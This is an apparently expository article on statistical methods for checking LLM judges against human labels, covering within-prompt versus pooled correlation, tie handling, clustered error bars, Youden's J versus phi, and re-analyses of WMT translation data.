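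The between-instance part is often large because some prompts are hard for every system. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found a pooled correlation of 0.47 for a judge that had to choose the best of four answers. Most of that correlation came from the between-instance part, and the within-prompt part contributed only about 0.06.

A within-instance correlation below the pooled one doesn't prove that the judge relies on the difficulty of the prompt. Answers to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, and this range restriction also lowers the within-instance correlation. Suppose that 80% of the variance in human scores lies between prompts, and that a judge returns the human score plus random error with half the variance of the human scores. This judge has no bias toward any prompt, but its correlation is 0.82 when pooled and 0.53 within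 prompts. However, range restriction alone can't produce a negative correlation like the one in the two-prompt example.

The opposite case is possible too. A judge that scored the answers 2, 2 and 1 on the first prompt and 5, 4 and 4 on the second would have a pooled correlation of −0.82 and an MSE of 9. It would still pick a best answer to each prompt every time. MSE therefore mixes the same two kinds of information, and we can separate them:

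MSE = average over prompts of (mean error on the prompt)² + average variance of the errors within a prompt

This gives 0.11 + 0.89 for the first judge and 9 + 0 for the second. Only the second term in each sum can affect which answer to a prompt ranks first.

Yes-or-no verdicts behave the same way. Suppose there are 100 prompts with five responses each, and 20 risky prompts have two bad responses each while the other 80 have none. A judge that flags every response to a risky prompt, and nothing else, catches all 40 bad responses but also flags 60 of the 460 good ones. Its pooled balanced accuracy is 0.93, but within each risky prompt it is 0.50 because the judge flags good and bad responses alike.

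### Which grouping answers which question

A judge used to choose the best of several answers to one prompt requires a within-instance measure. A pooled measure suits a judge used to send suspicious responses to a reviewer, because that task involves comparing responses to different prompts, usually with one cutoff for all traffic. Recognising prompts that are likely to draw bad responses helps with this task, so it should count towards the judge's score, as long as the golden set has roughly the same mix of prompts as the traffic.

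The per-system average shows whether the judge can tell one system's good outputs from its bad ones, which matters to a team monitoring a single product. If the golden set has one response per prompt, all from that product, the pooled and per-system figures are identical and a within-instance figure cannot be computed.

For ranking systems, the system-level measure is the most direct, but it rests on as many points as there are systems. The datasets that Gao and colleagues used had between 5 and 16. To test stability, they repeatedly divided the inputs into two random halves, ranked the judges on each half and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau-b. The average agreement was:

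| Grouping | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Per-instance average | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| System-level | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Per-system average | 0.65 | 0.64 |

They conclude that pooled Pearson correlation performs best overall, which is a reason to prefer it only when the pooled question is the right one. Differences between prompts can themselves make a pooled result stable. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025) reports positive pooled correlations even for translation measures that don't use the translation as input.

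A fifth grouping, by pair of systems, suits teams that combine a few human labels with many judge scores to estimate which of two systems is better. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, subtract one system's score from the other's on each input, correlate the human differences with the judge's across inputs, and square the correlation. When judge scores are plentiful, the result is approximately the share of human labels that the judge saves at the same precision. A correlation of 0.63 would save about 40%. A constant bias toward one system does no harm, because the human labels correct it. A judge that reliably reverses the differences also gets a high value, because the correlation is squared, so the figure is a poor guide to how well a judge will work without human labels.

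### What averaging over instances costs

Each correlation in a per-instance average comes from very few scores. If a judge ordered three answers at random, without ties, its Spearman correlation with an untied human ranking would have a standard deviation of 0.71. With 16 answers, the standard deviation would be 0.26. Averaging removes much of this noise, and the mean correlation over 200 prompts with three answers each would have a standard deviation of only 0.05.

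Averaging over instances has a second problem, which adding prompts doesn't solve. Each correlation divides by the spread of the scores within its own instance, so a trivial difference on one prompt can count as much as a large one on another. Suppose people score five answers 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4, and the judge gives its single 4 to a different answer. Two scores are off by one point, and the correlation is −0.25. If people score the answers 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the judge swaps the top two, two scores are again off by one point, but the correlation is 0.90. Instances like the first are common when labels are skewed. Dilanni and Deutsch raise this objection to averaging Pearson correlations over translation segments, noting that when all the translations but one are perfect, an insignificant error in that one becomes an extreme outlier.

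### Instances where the measure is undefined

Skewed labels also leave the correlation undefined for many instances. If 80% of labels are 5s and the labels within a prompt are independent, people will give all three answers the same score on 51% of prompts. The real share is probably higher, because answers to the same prompt tend to be similar.

Balanced accuracy can be computed for an instance only if it has at least one good and one bad response. If each instance is a prompt with five independent responses, 59% of prompts will have no bad response when 10% of responses are bad, and 95% will have none when 1% are bad.

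The treatment of undefined instances can change the result completely. Here is another invented set:

| Prompt | Human scores | Judge scores | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | undefined |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 4, 5 | undefined |
| 4 | 5, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | undefined |
| 5 | 5, 5, 4 | 5, 4, 5 | −0.5 |

| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Drop every undefined prompt | 0.25 |
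| Set every undefined prompt to 0 | 0.10 |
| Drop prompts with constant human scores, and set the rest of the undefined ones to 0 | 0.17 |
| Pool the differences within prompts | 0.82 |

Dropping every undefined prompt makes the set of prompts depend on the judge's own ties. Two judges may then have averages over different prompts, and a judge can raise its average by giving equal scores where the answers are hard to tell apart. Deutsch and colleagues showed this by rounding the scores of a translation metric. Setting every undefined prompt to zero keeps the prompts the same for all judges, but penalizes this judge on prompt 2, where it matched people exactly. The third treatment avoids both problems by dropping prompts based only on the human labels, but it ignores prompt 3, where the judge made a distinction that people didn't.

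The last treatment takes the difference in score between every two answers to the same prompt, once for the judge and once for people, and computes a single Pearson correlation from the differences across all prompts. Dilanni and Deutsch propose it as Pairwise Difference Pearson. When every prompt has the same number of answers, it equals both the "within" correlation in the formula above and the statistic that Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, recommend for studies that measure each person several times. In their illustration with ten people and five measurements each, this statistic is 0.96, while the correlation between the ten people's averages is 0.13.

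Pooling the differences uses prompts that have no correlation of their own. Prompt 3 lowers the result because it adds to the spread of the judge's scores but not to the covariance. Prompt 2 has no effect. The measure is undefined only if the judge or the people made no distinctions within any prompt. If the judge made none, Dilanni and Deutsch assign a 0.

The drawback is that prompts with large differences dominate. Prompt 1 supplies 86% of the within-prompt variance in this set, and without it the result would fall from 0.82 to −0.25. Dilanni and Deutsch found the same trade-off when they added artificial errors to human translation scores. Their measure was less affected by random noise than an average of per-segment correlations, but more affected by one extreme score. A team that mainly wants to avoid terrible answers may want prompts with a terrible answer to count most, but it should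 check how many such prompts there are.

Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties, the measure that Deutsch and colleagues prefer, is always defined. In this set, the judge gets 8 of the 15 pairs right, or 0.53. A judge that gives every answer the same score also gets 8 right, because 8 of the pairs are ties in the human scores. When labels are skewed, this measure should therefore be reported with the constant judge's score as a baseline.

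For yes-or-no verdicts, a team can pool all pairs of one good and one bad response to the same prompt. The judge scores 1 for flagging only the bad response, ½ for flagging both or neither, and 0 for flagging only the good one. Within a single prompt, the average score equals balanced accuracy. Prompts whose responses are all good or all bad contribute no pairs, which is reasonable because they can't show whether the judge separates good from bad responses to the same prompt.

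### Averaging over criteria

Many judges check each response against several yes-or-no criteria, so their verdicts can also be grouped by criterion. Micro-averaging pools all the verdicts before computing the measure, while macro-averaging computes it for each criterion and averages the results. In an example from Rao and Callison-Burch, criterion A applies to 80% of responses and is easy to judge, with a kappa of 0.9, while criterion B applies to 5% and is hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.2. The macro-average is 0.55, but they put the pooled kappa at around 0.85.

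They attribute the high pooled figure to the dominance of criterion A. The difference between the criteria also matters, for the same reason as the difference between prompts. Suppose both criteria have the same number of verdicts, and the judge marks each criterion as met as often as people do. Pooled kappa is then 0.89, of which 0.58 comes solely from A being met far more often than B. A judge that assigned verdicts at random within each criterion, at the same rates, would have a kappa of 0 on each criterion but 0.58 when they are pooled.

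The macro-average avoids this inflation but gives half the total weight to criterion B, which only five responses in a hundred meet. A team that acts only on an overall verdict can instead combine the criteria into one pass or fail per response before comparing the judge with people. The result depends on the weights and the pass mark, and may follow either criterion or neither. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting all three figures when there are more than a few criteria.

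### Resampling whole instances

A judge that misreads a prompt will probably misgrade several of the responses to it. A bootstrap that draws single responses treats these as independent errors, so its confidence intervals are usually too narrow. Resampling whole prompts, with all their responses, fixes this. For the same reason, Rao and Callison-Burch advise keeping all the criteria for a response together. The advice applies to both pooled measures and per-instance averages.

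Accuracy and MSE are simple averages, so a formula can replace the bootstrap. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s − m)(s′ − m))

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n the number of items and m their average value. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items, s and s′, from the same group. For a judge's MSE, s is the squared error on one response. If each prompt has k responses and their values of s correlate at c, the variance of the average grows by a factor of about 1 + (k − 1)c. With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 1,000 responses provide about as much information as 333 independent ones.

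Miller's examples are language models' test scores, but the arithmetic is the same. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each problem in ten languages, and only 1.10 on a reading comprehension test with about three questions per passage.

Votes from several judges on the same item may not be independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten judges that compared pairs of responses and found an average correlation of 0.206 between their errors. Treating their votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that assumed independence was significant 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each pair once.

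Confidence intervals from resampling prompts reflect uncertainty about the prompts but treat the systems as fixed. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, tested whether such intervals also hold for new systems. They randomly halved the systems and inputs of three datasets, computed a 95% interval on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other.

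| What the bootstrap resampled | System-level correlation | Per-instance average |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs only | 58–70% | 62–73% |
| Systems only | 76–81% | 72–73% |
| Both | 82–98% | 88–93% |

An interval that covers the true correlation 95% of the time should contain the correlation from the other half only about 83% of the time, because that correlation is an equally noisy estimate. By that standard, resampling both systems and inputs gives intervals that are adequate or slightly cautious, while resampling inputs alone gives intervals that are clearly too narrow for new systems.

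Resampling the systems works poorly when there are only a few. With three systems, one resample in nine consists of a single system repeated three times, which leaves the system-level correlation undefined. A team can instead resample the prompts alone and state that the interval applies only to those three systems.

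## Choosing a judge to compare models: worked cases and a simulation

A team can compare two versions of a model by running a judge on responses from both and taking the difference between the shares it flags. Collot and colleagues argue that balanced accuracy is the right measure for choosing that judge. They support this with algebra, two pairs of real judges and a simulation. The algebra is correct, but it leaves out the noise in the judge's verdicts, and noise can change which judge is better.

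### Youden's J as a slope

Let x be the true prevalence of bad responses in a model's output. The judge flags a share TPR of the bad responses and a share FPR of the good ones (FPR, the false-positive rate, is one minus the true-negative rate). Therefore

share flagged = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x) = FPR + J × x

This is a straight line with slope J. If the judge has the same error rates on two models, FPR cancels when we subtract one flagged share from the other:

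difference in share flagged = J × true difference in prevalence

Suppose a judge flags 80% of bad responses and 10% of good ones, so J is 0.7. If a new version of a model cuts bad responses from 10% to 6%, the share of responses the judge flags falls from 17% to 14.2%, a drop of 2.8 points when the true drop is 4. A judge with a J of 0 would show no difference, and one with a negative J would show an increase.

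Collot and colleagues conclude that a judge with a higher J preserves more of the true difference and gives a stronger, more reliable signal. Their formula implies a larger difference but not a more reliable one, because a larger difference is easier to detect only if the random variation around it hasn't grown as much.

### Two pairs of judges

The worked cases come from two of Meta's proprietary golden sets, one for safety violations and one for compliance with a required response format. Each set has 1,000 responses, and prevalence is 8.3% in the safety set and 20% in the format set. Each case compares two judges, and we call the one that flags more responses the stricter judge.

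| | Safety: stricter | Safety: more lenient | Format: stricter | Format: more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP / FP / TN / FN | 63 / 133 / 784 / 20 | 47 / 69 / 848 / 36 | 50 / 20 / 780 / 150 | 40 / 0 / 800 / 160 |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| True-negative rate | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
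| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with bad responses as the positive class and one with good responses. On the safety set, accuracy, F1 and macro-F1 are all higher for the more lenient judge, and only balanced accuracy is higher for the stricter one. On the format set, only accuracy is higher for the more lenient judge.

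Collot and colleagues say that balanced accuracy correctly identifies the better judge in both cases, but "better" here only means having the higher J. They don't report using these judges to compare any models, so the cases show that the measures disagree but don't show which of them is right.

The slope also doesn't determine the height of the line. On the safety set, where 8.3% of responses are bad, the stricter judge flags 19.6% and the more lenient one 11.6%. A team that publishes the raw rate would be closer to the truth with the more lenient judge, despite its lower J.

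The gaps are uncertain too. The safety set has only 83 bad responses. If we treat the two judges' results as independent samples, the gap in J of 0.123 has a standard error of 0.073. That puts it about 1.7 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. On the format set, the gap is 0.6 standard errors from zero.

Both judges presumably graded the same responses, so their results aren't independent. If the stricter safety judge flagged everything the other flagged and more, the gap would be 2.8 standard errors. If their mistakes overlapped as little as the counts allow, it would be 1.4. Which figure applies depends on the verdicts for individual responses, which can't be recovered from four totals per judge. A team choosing between judges should keep those verdicts and resample the responses, keeping both judges' verdicts on each response together.

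### The simulation

The simulation does test judges on model comparisons. Each of its 100,000 scenarios has five models, with true prevalences drawn uniformly between 1% and 50%, and three judges, whose true-positive and false-positive rates are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The procedure in each scenario is:

1. Apply every judge to a sample of responses from each model, and count how many of the ten pairs of models it puts in the right order. The judge with the highest share is the best one for that scenario.
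2. Apply every judge to a separate golden set, and compute balanced accuracy, macro-F1, accuracy and F1.
3. For each measure, check whether the judge with the highest value is also the best one, and how much ranking accuracy is lost if it isn't.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
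| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

A loss of 0.1 means one more pair of models is in the wrong order. Collot and colleagues write that choosing a judge by accuracy or F1 produces roughly 30–50% more ranking error than choosing by balanced accuracy. Their figures imply a larger difference, with a loss twice as high for accuracy and almost three times as high for F1 as for balanced accuracy.

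Balanced accuracy had the smallest loss whether bad responses made up 30–70%, 5–20% or 0.5–5% of the golden set, and it was always the best or joint best at finding the right judge. Accuracy's loss more than doubled from the 30–70% range to the 0.5–5% range, where it became the worst measure. Every measure improved as the golden set grew from 25 labels, but the gains largely levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 labels. Balanced accuracy stayed ahead at every golden set size, and also when the number of responses per model varied from 25 to 51,000.

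The sample sizes behind the main result are unclear. The main text gives 200 responses per model and a golden set of 800, but the appendix gives both sizes as 2,000 for the same table. The two accounts can hardly both be right, because the paper's other runs show that the results depend on these sizes.

A bigger problem is that the simulation draws both error rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of all judges flag good responses more often than bad ones. In one scenario in eight, all three judges do. Real candidates would rarely be this poor, because a team would notice such a judge and discard it or reverse its verdicts.

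These judges probably account for much of balanced accuracy's advantage. Suppose 5% of a golden set is bad. A judge that flags 10% of bad responses and 20% of good ones has an accuracy of 0.77, while one that flags 80% of bad responses and 30% of good ones has an accuracy of 0.71. Selecting by accuracy favors the first judge, which would rank models backwards. Selecting by balanced accuracy avoids this mistake, except when sampling error causes it.

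Phi and kappa also never rank a judge that is worse than chance above one that is better than chance, because both always have the same sign as J. The simulation included neither, so it shows that balanced accuracy beats measures that can produce this error, but not whether it beats other measures that can't.

### Noise and phi squared

We can compare J and phi by working out how precisely a judge measures prevalence. If the error rates are known, we can recover the true prevalence by solving the equation of the line:

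corrected prevalence = (share flagged − FPR) / J

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. *Adjusting for Misclassification* (2013), a paper on counting US farms, traces the study of bias from misclassified items to Bross in 1954. It credits Tenenbein, in 1970, with the design that judge validation now uses. In that design, a small sample gets both true and fallible labels, and a larger one gets only fallible labels.

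With p and q again for the true prevalence and the share flagged, the flagged share has a variance of q(1 − q)/n over n verdicts. Subtracting a known FPR doesn't change that variance, and dividing by J divides it by J²:

variance of corrected prevalence = q(1 − q) / (n × J²)

Phi equals J × √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))), so J² / (q(1 − q)) is the same as phi² / (p(1 − p)). Substituting gives

variance of corrected prevalence = (p(1 − p) / n) / phi²

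The part in brackets is the variance we would get from n human labels, so a judge's n verdicts are worth n × phi² human labels. The information formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lead to the same ratio. A verdict carries J² / (q(1 − q)) units of information about prevalence and a human label carries 1 / (p(1 − p)), and dividing the first by the second gives phi².

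The result also applies to comparing two models, if they have similar prevalences and we sample their responses independently. Measured in standard errors, the difference the judge's labels give is about phi times the difference that human labels on the same number of responses would give. Correcting both rates with the same J doesn't change this ratio, because it scales the difference and its standard error equally.

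For the four judges at Meta, this gives:

| | Safety: stricter | Safety: more lenient | Format: stricter | Format: more lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |
| Phi | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Human labels that 1,000 verdicts are worth | 182 | 179 | 124 | 167 |

On the safety set the judges are nearly tied. The stricter one shows a larger difference between models, but it also flags more responses, which adds almost exactly enough noise to cancel the advantage. On the format set, phi prefers the judge that balanced accuracy rejects. The more lenient judge raised no false alarms, and its 1,000 verdicts carry about a third more information. (This gap in phi is only about 1.1 standard errors if we again treat the judges as independent, so neither measure has strong evidence for its choice.)

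Suppose a team samples 1,000 responses from each of two models, and the judges' rates in the table are exact. If 10% of one model's responses and 7% of the other's are unsafe, either safety judge has an 85% chance of ranking the models correctly. If 22% and 18% of responses break the format, the chance is 78% with the stricter format judge and 82% with the more lenient one. With human labels, the chance would be about 99% in both comparisons.

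Kappa is higher for the more lenient judge on the safety set and for the stricter one on the format set. Phi is higher for the other judge in both cases. Kappa doesn't appear in the variance formula, so it is less useful than phi for choosing a judge here.

### When slope matters more than noise

Phi has to be calculated at the prevalence of bad responses in the models under comparison, which may differ from that in the golden set. The ranking of the two safety judges by phi reverses at a prevalence of about 7%. If 1% of responses are bad, the more lenient judge is slightly better, with a phi of 0.18 against 0.17, because false alarms dominate. If 30% are bad, the stricter judge is better, with a phi of 0.60 against 0.54. Choosing a judge by its phi on a golden set with many added bad cases could therefore favour the wrong one.

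Noise matters most when the models are close, bad responses are rare and the sample is small. With enough verdicts it becomes negligible, and any judge with a positive J will rank the models correctly as long as its error rates are the same for every model.

The slope matters more when people read the raw difference as the size of an improvement. Suppose a team will release a new version only if the flagged rate falls by at least 1.6 points. A true drop from 10% to 7% appears as 1.8 points with the stricter safety judge and as 1.5 points with the more lenient one, so the team would release the version if it used the first judge but not the second. Dividing the measured drop by each judge's J before applying the rule would remove this discrepancy.

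J can also be the better choice when a team doesn't yet know what prevalence to expect, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. In the simulation, where the models' average prevalence is about 25%, selecting by J or by phi would probably give the same judge in most scenarios.

### How many human labels a judge can save

If we know a judge's error rates exactly, n of its verdicts are worth n × phi² human labels. A million verdicts from the stricter safety judge would then be worth about 182,000 human labels. In practice, we have to estimate the error rates from human labels, which limits how many labels the judge can save.

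Suppose a team draws m responses at random from one model's output, has people label them, and uses them to estimate the judge's error rates. It then applies the correction to an unlimited number of verdicts on the same model. Splitting the variance of the verdicts into a part within each class and a part between the classes turns Lee and colleagues' variance formula into

variance of corrected prevalence = (p(1 − p) / m) × (1/phi² − 1)

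Using the m labels without a judge gives a variance of p(1 − p)/m. The correction therefore helps only if phi² is above 0.5 (phi above about 0.71). With either safety judge, using 1,000 labels for the correction would give about the same precision as counting the bad responses among 220 labeled responses.

Lee and colleagues stated an equivalent condition in terms of the class rates and checked whether real judges meet it. None of seven judges met it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

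Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the prevalence among the human-labelled responses and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's verdicts on the whole sample and its verdicts on those responses. The adjustment is given less weight when the judge is poor. With the best weight and unlimited verdicts, the variance is (p(1 − p)/m) × (1 − phi²), so in a large sample, using the judge can't make the estimate less precise than using the human labels alone.

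Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove that no other unbiased method can do better when both labels and verdicts are yes-or-no and the method treats the judge as a black box. With r for the Pearson correlation between verdicts and human labels, which is phi in this case,

effective number of human labels ≤ m / (1 − r²)

For the safety judges, the limit is 1.22 times the number of labels collected. For the format judges, it is 1.14 and 1.20, and the more lenient judge again has the higher limit. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.81 therefore saves a team at most 18% of its human labels, however many verdicts it provides.

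Dorner and colleagues also show that r² is at most 0.5 if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge catches all ten errors but also rejects ten correct answers. The judge is right 90% of the time, its r² is 0.44, and each human label counts as 1.8 labels.

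In their experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of human labels only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The twofold limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be true of many safety and formatting rules.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated statistical tests that combine human labels with judge scores. Adding the judge scores was equivalent to having about 1.57 times as many human labels on average at an r² of 0.4, and about 2.3 times as many at 0.6. Arawjo advises aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and not using a judge with an r² below 0.2, where the gain can be as small as 6%. All four of Meta's judges fall below 0.2 on their golden sets.

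That advice applies when a team collects new human labels for each comparison. A team that already knows a judge's error rates from earlier work can still use a judge with a low phi, because it can easily collect many verdicts and average out their noise. But the team has to assume that those error rates also hold for the new models.

### Error rates that differ between models

The slope formula assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake, equally often, on both models. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this, and mention judges that favour outputs from their own model family. If the error rates change from model 1 to model 2,

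difference in share flagged = J × (x₂ − x₁) + x₂ × (change in TPR) + (1 − x₂) × (change in FPR)

with J measured on model 1. More verdicts don't shrink the last two terms. When bad responses are rare, 1 − x₂ is close to 1, so nearly the whole change in FPR goes into the result.

The models with 10% and 7% unsafe responses appear equally safe if the stricter safety judge's false-positive rate is 2.0 points higher on the safer model, and any larger gap reverses their order. For the more lenient judge, a gap of 1.6 points makes them appear equally safe. A higher J therefore gives more protection against a shift of fixed size. But if false-positive rates shift in proportion to their size, the more lenient judge gives more protection, because its rate would have to rise by 21% to hide the difference, compared with 14% for the stricter judge.

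Improving a model can change the judge's error rates. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions graded against a judge's own answers. They assume that every evaluated model is right whenever the judge is, and sometimes when the judge is wrong. The models then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, and the judge marks each extra correct answer as an error. If the judge is right on 80% of questions, a model that is right on 85% scores 95%, and one that is right on 90% scores 90%.

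A judge that often agrees with people can still reverse the order of two models. A judge with 85% agreement can overstate one model's rate by up to 15 points and understate another's by as much, so without further assumptions it can reliably rank only models that differ by more than 30 points.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives a real example using MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. In biology, one of the judges, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's reasoning and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. It accepted 75% of Gemma 3's correct responses and 99% of Qwen 2.5's.

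| Gemma 3's lead in biology, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with error rates from Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with error rates measured on one model made the mistake worse, because the correction divides the bias by J. Both estimates had 95% intervals that excluded zero. Using error rates measured separately for each model removed this false confidence but gave intervals about 100 points wide. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

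Fiedler suggests measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero. Passing this check isn't enough. In mathematics, the interval for the difference included zero for both judges, and the models were almost equally accurate. But the correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, and both intervals excluded zero.

A good agreement score doesn't make a judge's raw verdicts safe to use for comparisons either. In one of Arawjo's simulated cases, a biased judge agreed with people at a kappa of 0.81, but tests on its yes-or-no verdicts found a difference between identical conditions about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

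Error rates can also vary within the output of one system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers prevalence weighted by how many people see each item. If widely seen items are harder to judge, error rates measured on a validation set chosen for convenience will misstate both the bias and its correction.

Checking for a harmful shift takes many labels. For the stricter safety judge, a 2-point difference between the false-positive rates on two models reaches two standard errors only with about 2,500 human-labelled good responses from each model. A team with that many labels hardly needs the judge for this comparison, because with the human labels alone, the gap between 10% and 7% would be about four standard errors. Reusing a judge's error rates therefore saves the most labels when a team has too few to check that those rates still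 hold.

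## Re-analyses of data already scored by people

Each year the WMT conference publishes the human scores it has collected, along with the scores of dozens of automatic judges. Researchers can keep both sets of scores fixed and change only the measure that compares them, so any change in the ranking of the judges must come from the measure. Findings about a measure still hold because they mostly follow from its formula, but findings about which judge is best go out of date quickly. Most of the judges in these studies run on models from 2025 or earlier.

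### Ties in translation data

Deutsch and colleagues used WMT data from 2022, in which 13 to 15 systems had translated the same segments, most of them single sentences. Expert translators had marked the errors in each translation. A translation's score was the sum of the penalties for its errors, so all error-free translations tied. In English–German, 53% of the pairs of translations of the same segment tied, and in 40% of the pairs neither translation had any error. The share of ties was 42% in Chinese–English and 44% in English–Russian.

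The judges' tie rates differed much more. MetricX and COMET-22, neural networks trained to predict human scores, return long decimals and tied at most 1.3% of pairs. GPT-4, which only received instructions to score each translation, tied between 47% and 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. MaTESe, which marks errors and adds up penalties as the translators did, tied as many as 81%.

The effect of these ties on the ranking depends on the measure. These are some of the English–German results, with ranks among 18 judges in brackets:

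| Judge | Tau-b | Older WMT tau | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 0.605 (1) |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 0.594 (3) |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 0.582 (4) |
| GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 0.573 (6) |
| Constant judge | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 0.534 (18) |

The older tau, which WMT used in seven of the years from 2010 to 2020, is (C − D − J) / (C + D + J), where the letters mean the same as in tau-b. It leaves out the pairs that people tied and counts a pair as an error if only the judge tied it. When Deutsch and colleagues broke MaTESe's ties at random, its tau rose from −0.459 to about 0.15. The older tau is unsuitable for any judge that gives whole numbers, because adding noise to a judge's scores can improve the result this much.

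Tau-b has a different weakness. It is undefined when all of a segment's translations get the same score, and those segments are left out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues sorted MetricX's scores into a few bins of equal width. When a segment's translations had similar scores, they often all landed in one bin, so the segment was dropped. The dropped segments tended to be the ones that were hardest for the judge. With few bins, the average tau-b over the remaining segments rose by a large margin, although the binning had only removed information.

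This can happen unintentionally. MaTESe's 0.281 is an average over 773 segments, while MetricX's 0.270 is an average over 1,133. On the same 773 segments, MetricX averages 0.296, which is higher than MaTESe's score. Any per-instance average should therefore include the number of instances, and a fair comparison of two judges should use the same instances for both.

### Accuracy with credit for ties

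Pairwise accuracy with credit for ties, the measure that Deutsch and colleagues prefer, avoids both problems. With T for the pairs that both the judge and people tied,

tie-aware accuracy = (C + T) / (C + D + H + J + T)

In their six-output example, where the two judges had almost the same tau-b, the judge that only swaps two outputs gets 0.93 and the one that separates the four tied outputs gets 0.60. The older WMT tau gives the second judge a perfect 1.

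On its own, this accuracy would be unfair to judges such as MetricX, which almost never give two translations exactly the same score. Deutsch and colleagues therefore add a step called tie calibration:

1. List the differences between the judge's scores for all pairs of translations of the same segment.
2. Try each difference as a threshold, and treat a pair as tied if its scores differ by no more than that.
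3. Keep the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

A threshold larger than the largest score difference turns every pair into a tie, so calibration can always give a judge at least the accuracy of a constant judge. In the 2022 data, the judge REUSE had a negative tau-b, but its calibrated accuracy matched the constant judge's to three decimals.

When most labels are the same, this makes a useless judge look almost as good as the best one. Dilanni and Deutsch report results for 2024, when one of the judges gave every translation of a segment the same score.

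| Data | Constant within segments | Best judge | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 0.534 | 0.605 | 15% |
| English–German, 2024 | 0.429 | 0.542 | 20% |
| English–Spanish, 2024 | 0.680 | 0.689 | 3% |

The last column gives the best judge's lead over the constant judge as a fraction of the largest possible lead. In English–Spanish, all 26 judges are within 0.009 of each other. An accuracy of 0.689 there is much weaker evidence of skill than 0.542 in English–German.

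A judge can also get much of its accuracy just from predicting ties. Deutsch and colleagues found that COMET-22 predicted ties more reliably than it ordered pairs that people had scored differently, and that calibration placed MetricX's ties mostly among high-scoring translations. They suggest computing precision and recall separately for ties and for correct orderings. The figures for orderings are the relevant ones for a team that wants the judge to pick the better of two answers.

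With a threshold of 1, scores of 1 and 2 tie, and so do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 do not, so calibrated ties don't produce a consistent ranking. A threshold also may not carry over to new data. In Chinese–English, people tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022, and the best threshold for one year worked badly for the other. In English–German, switching thresholds between the years changed accuracy by only about 2%.

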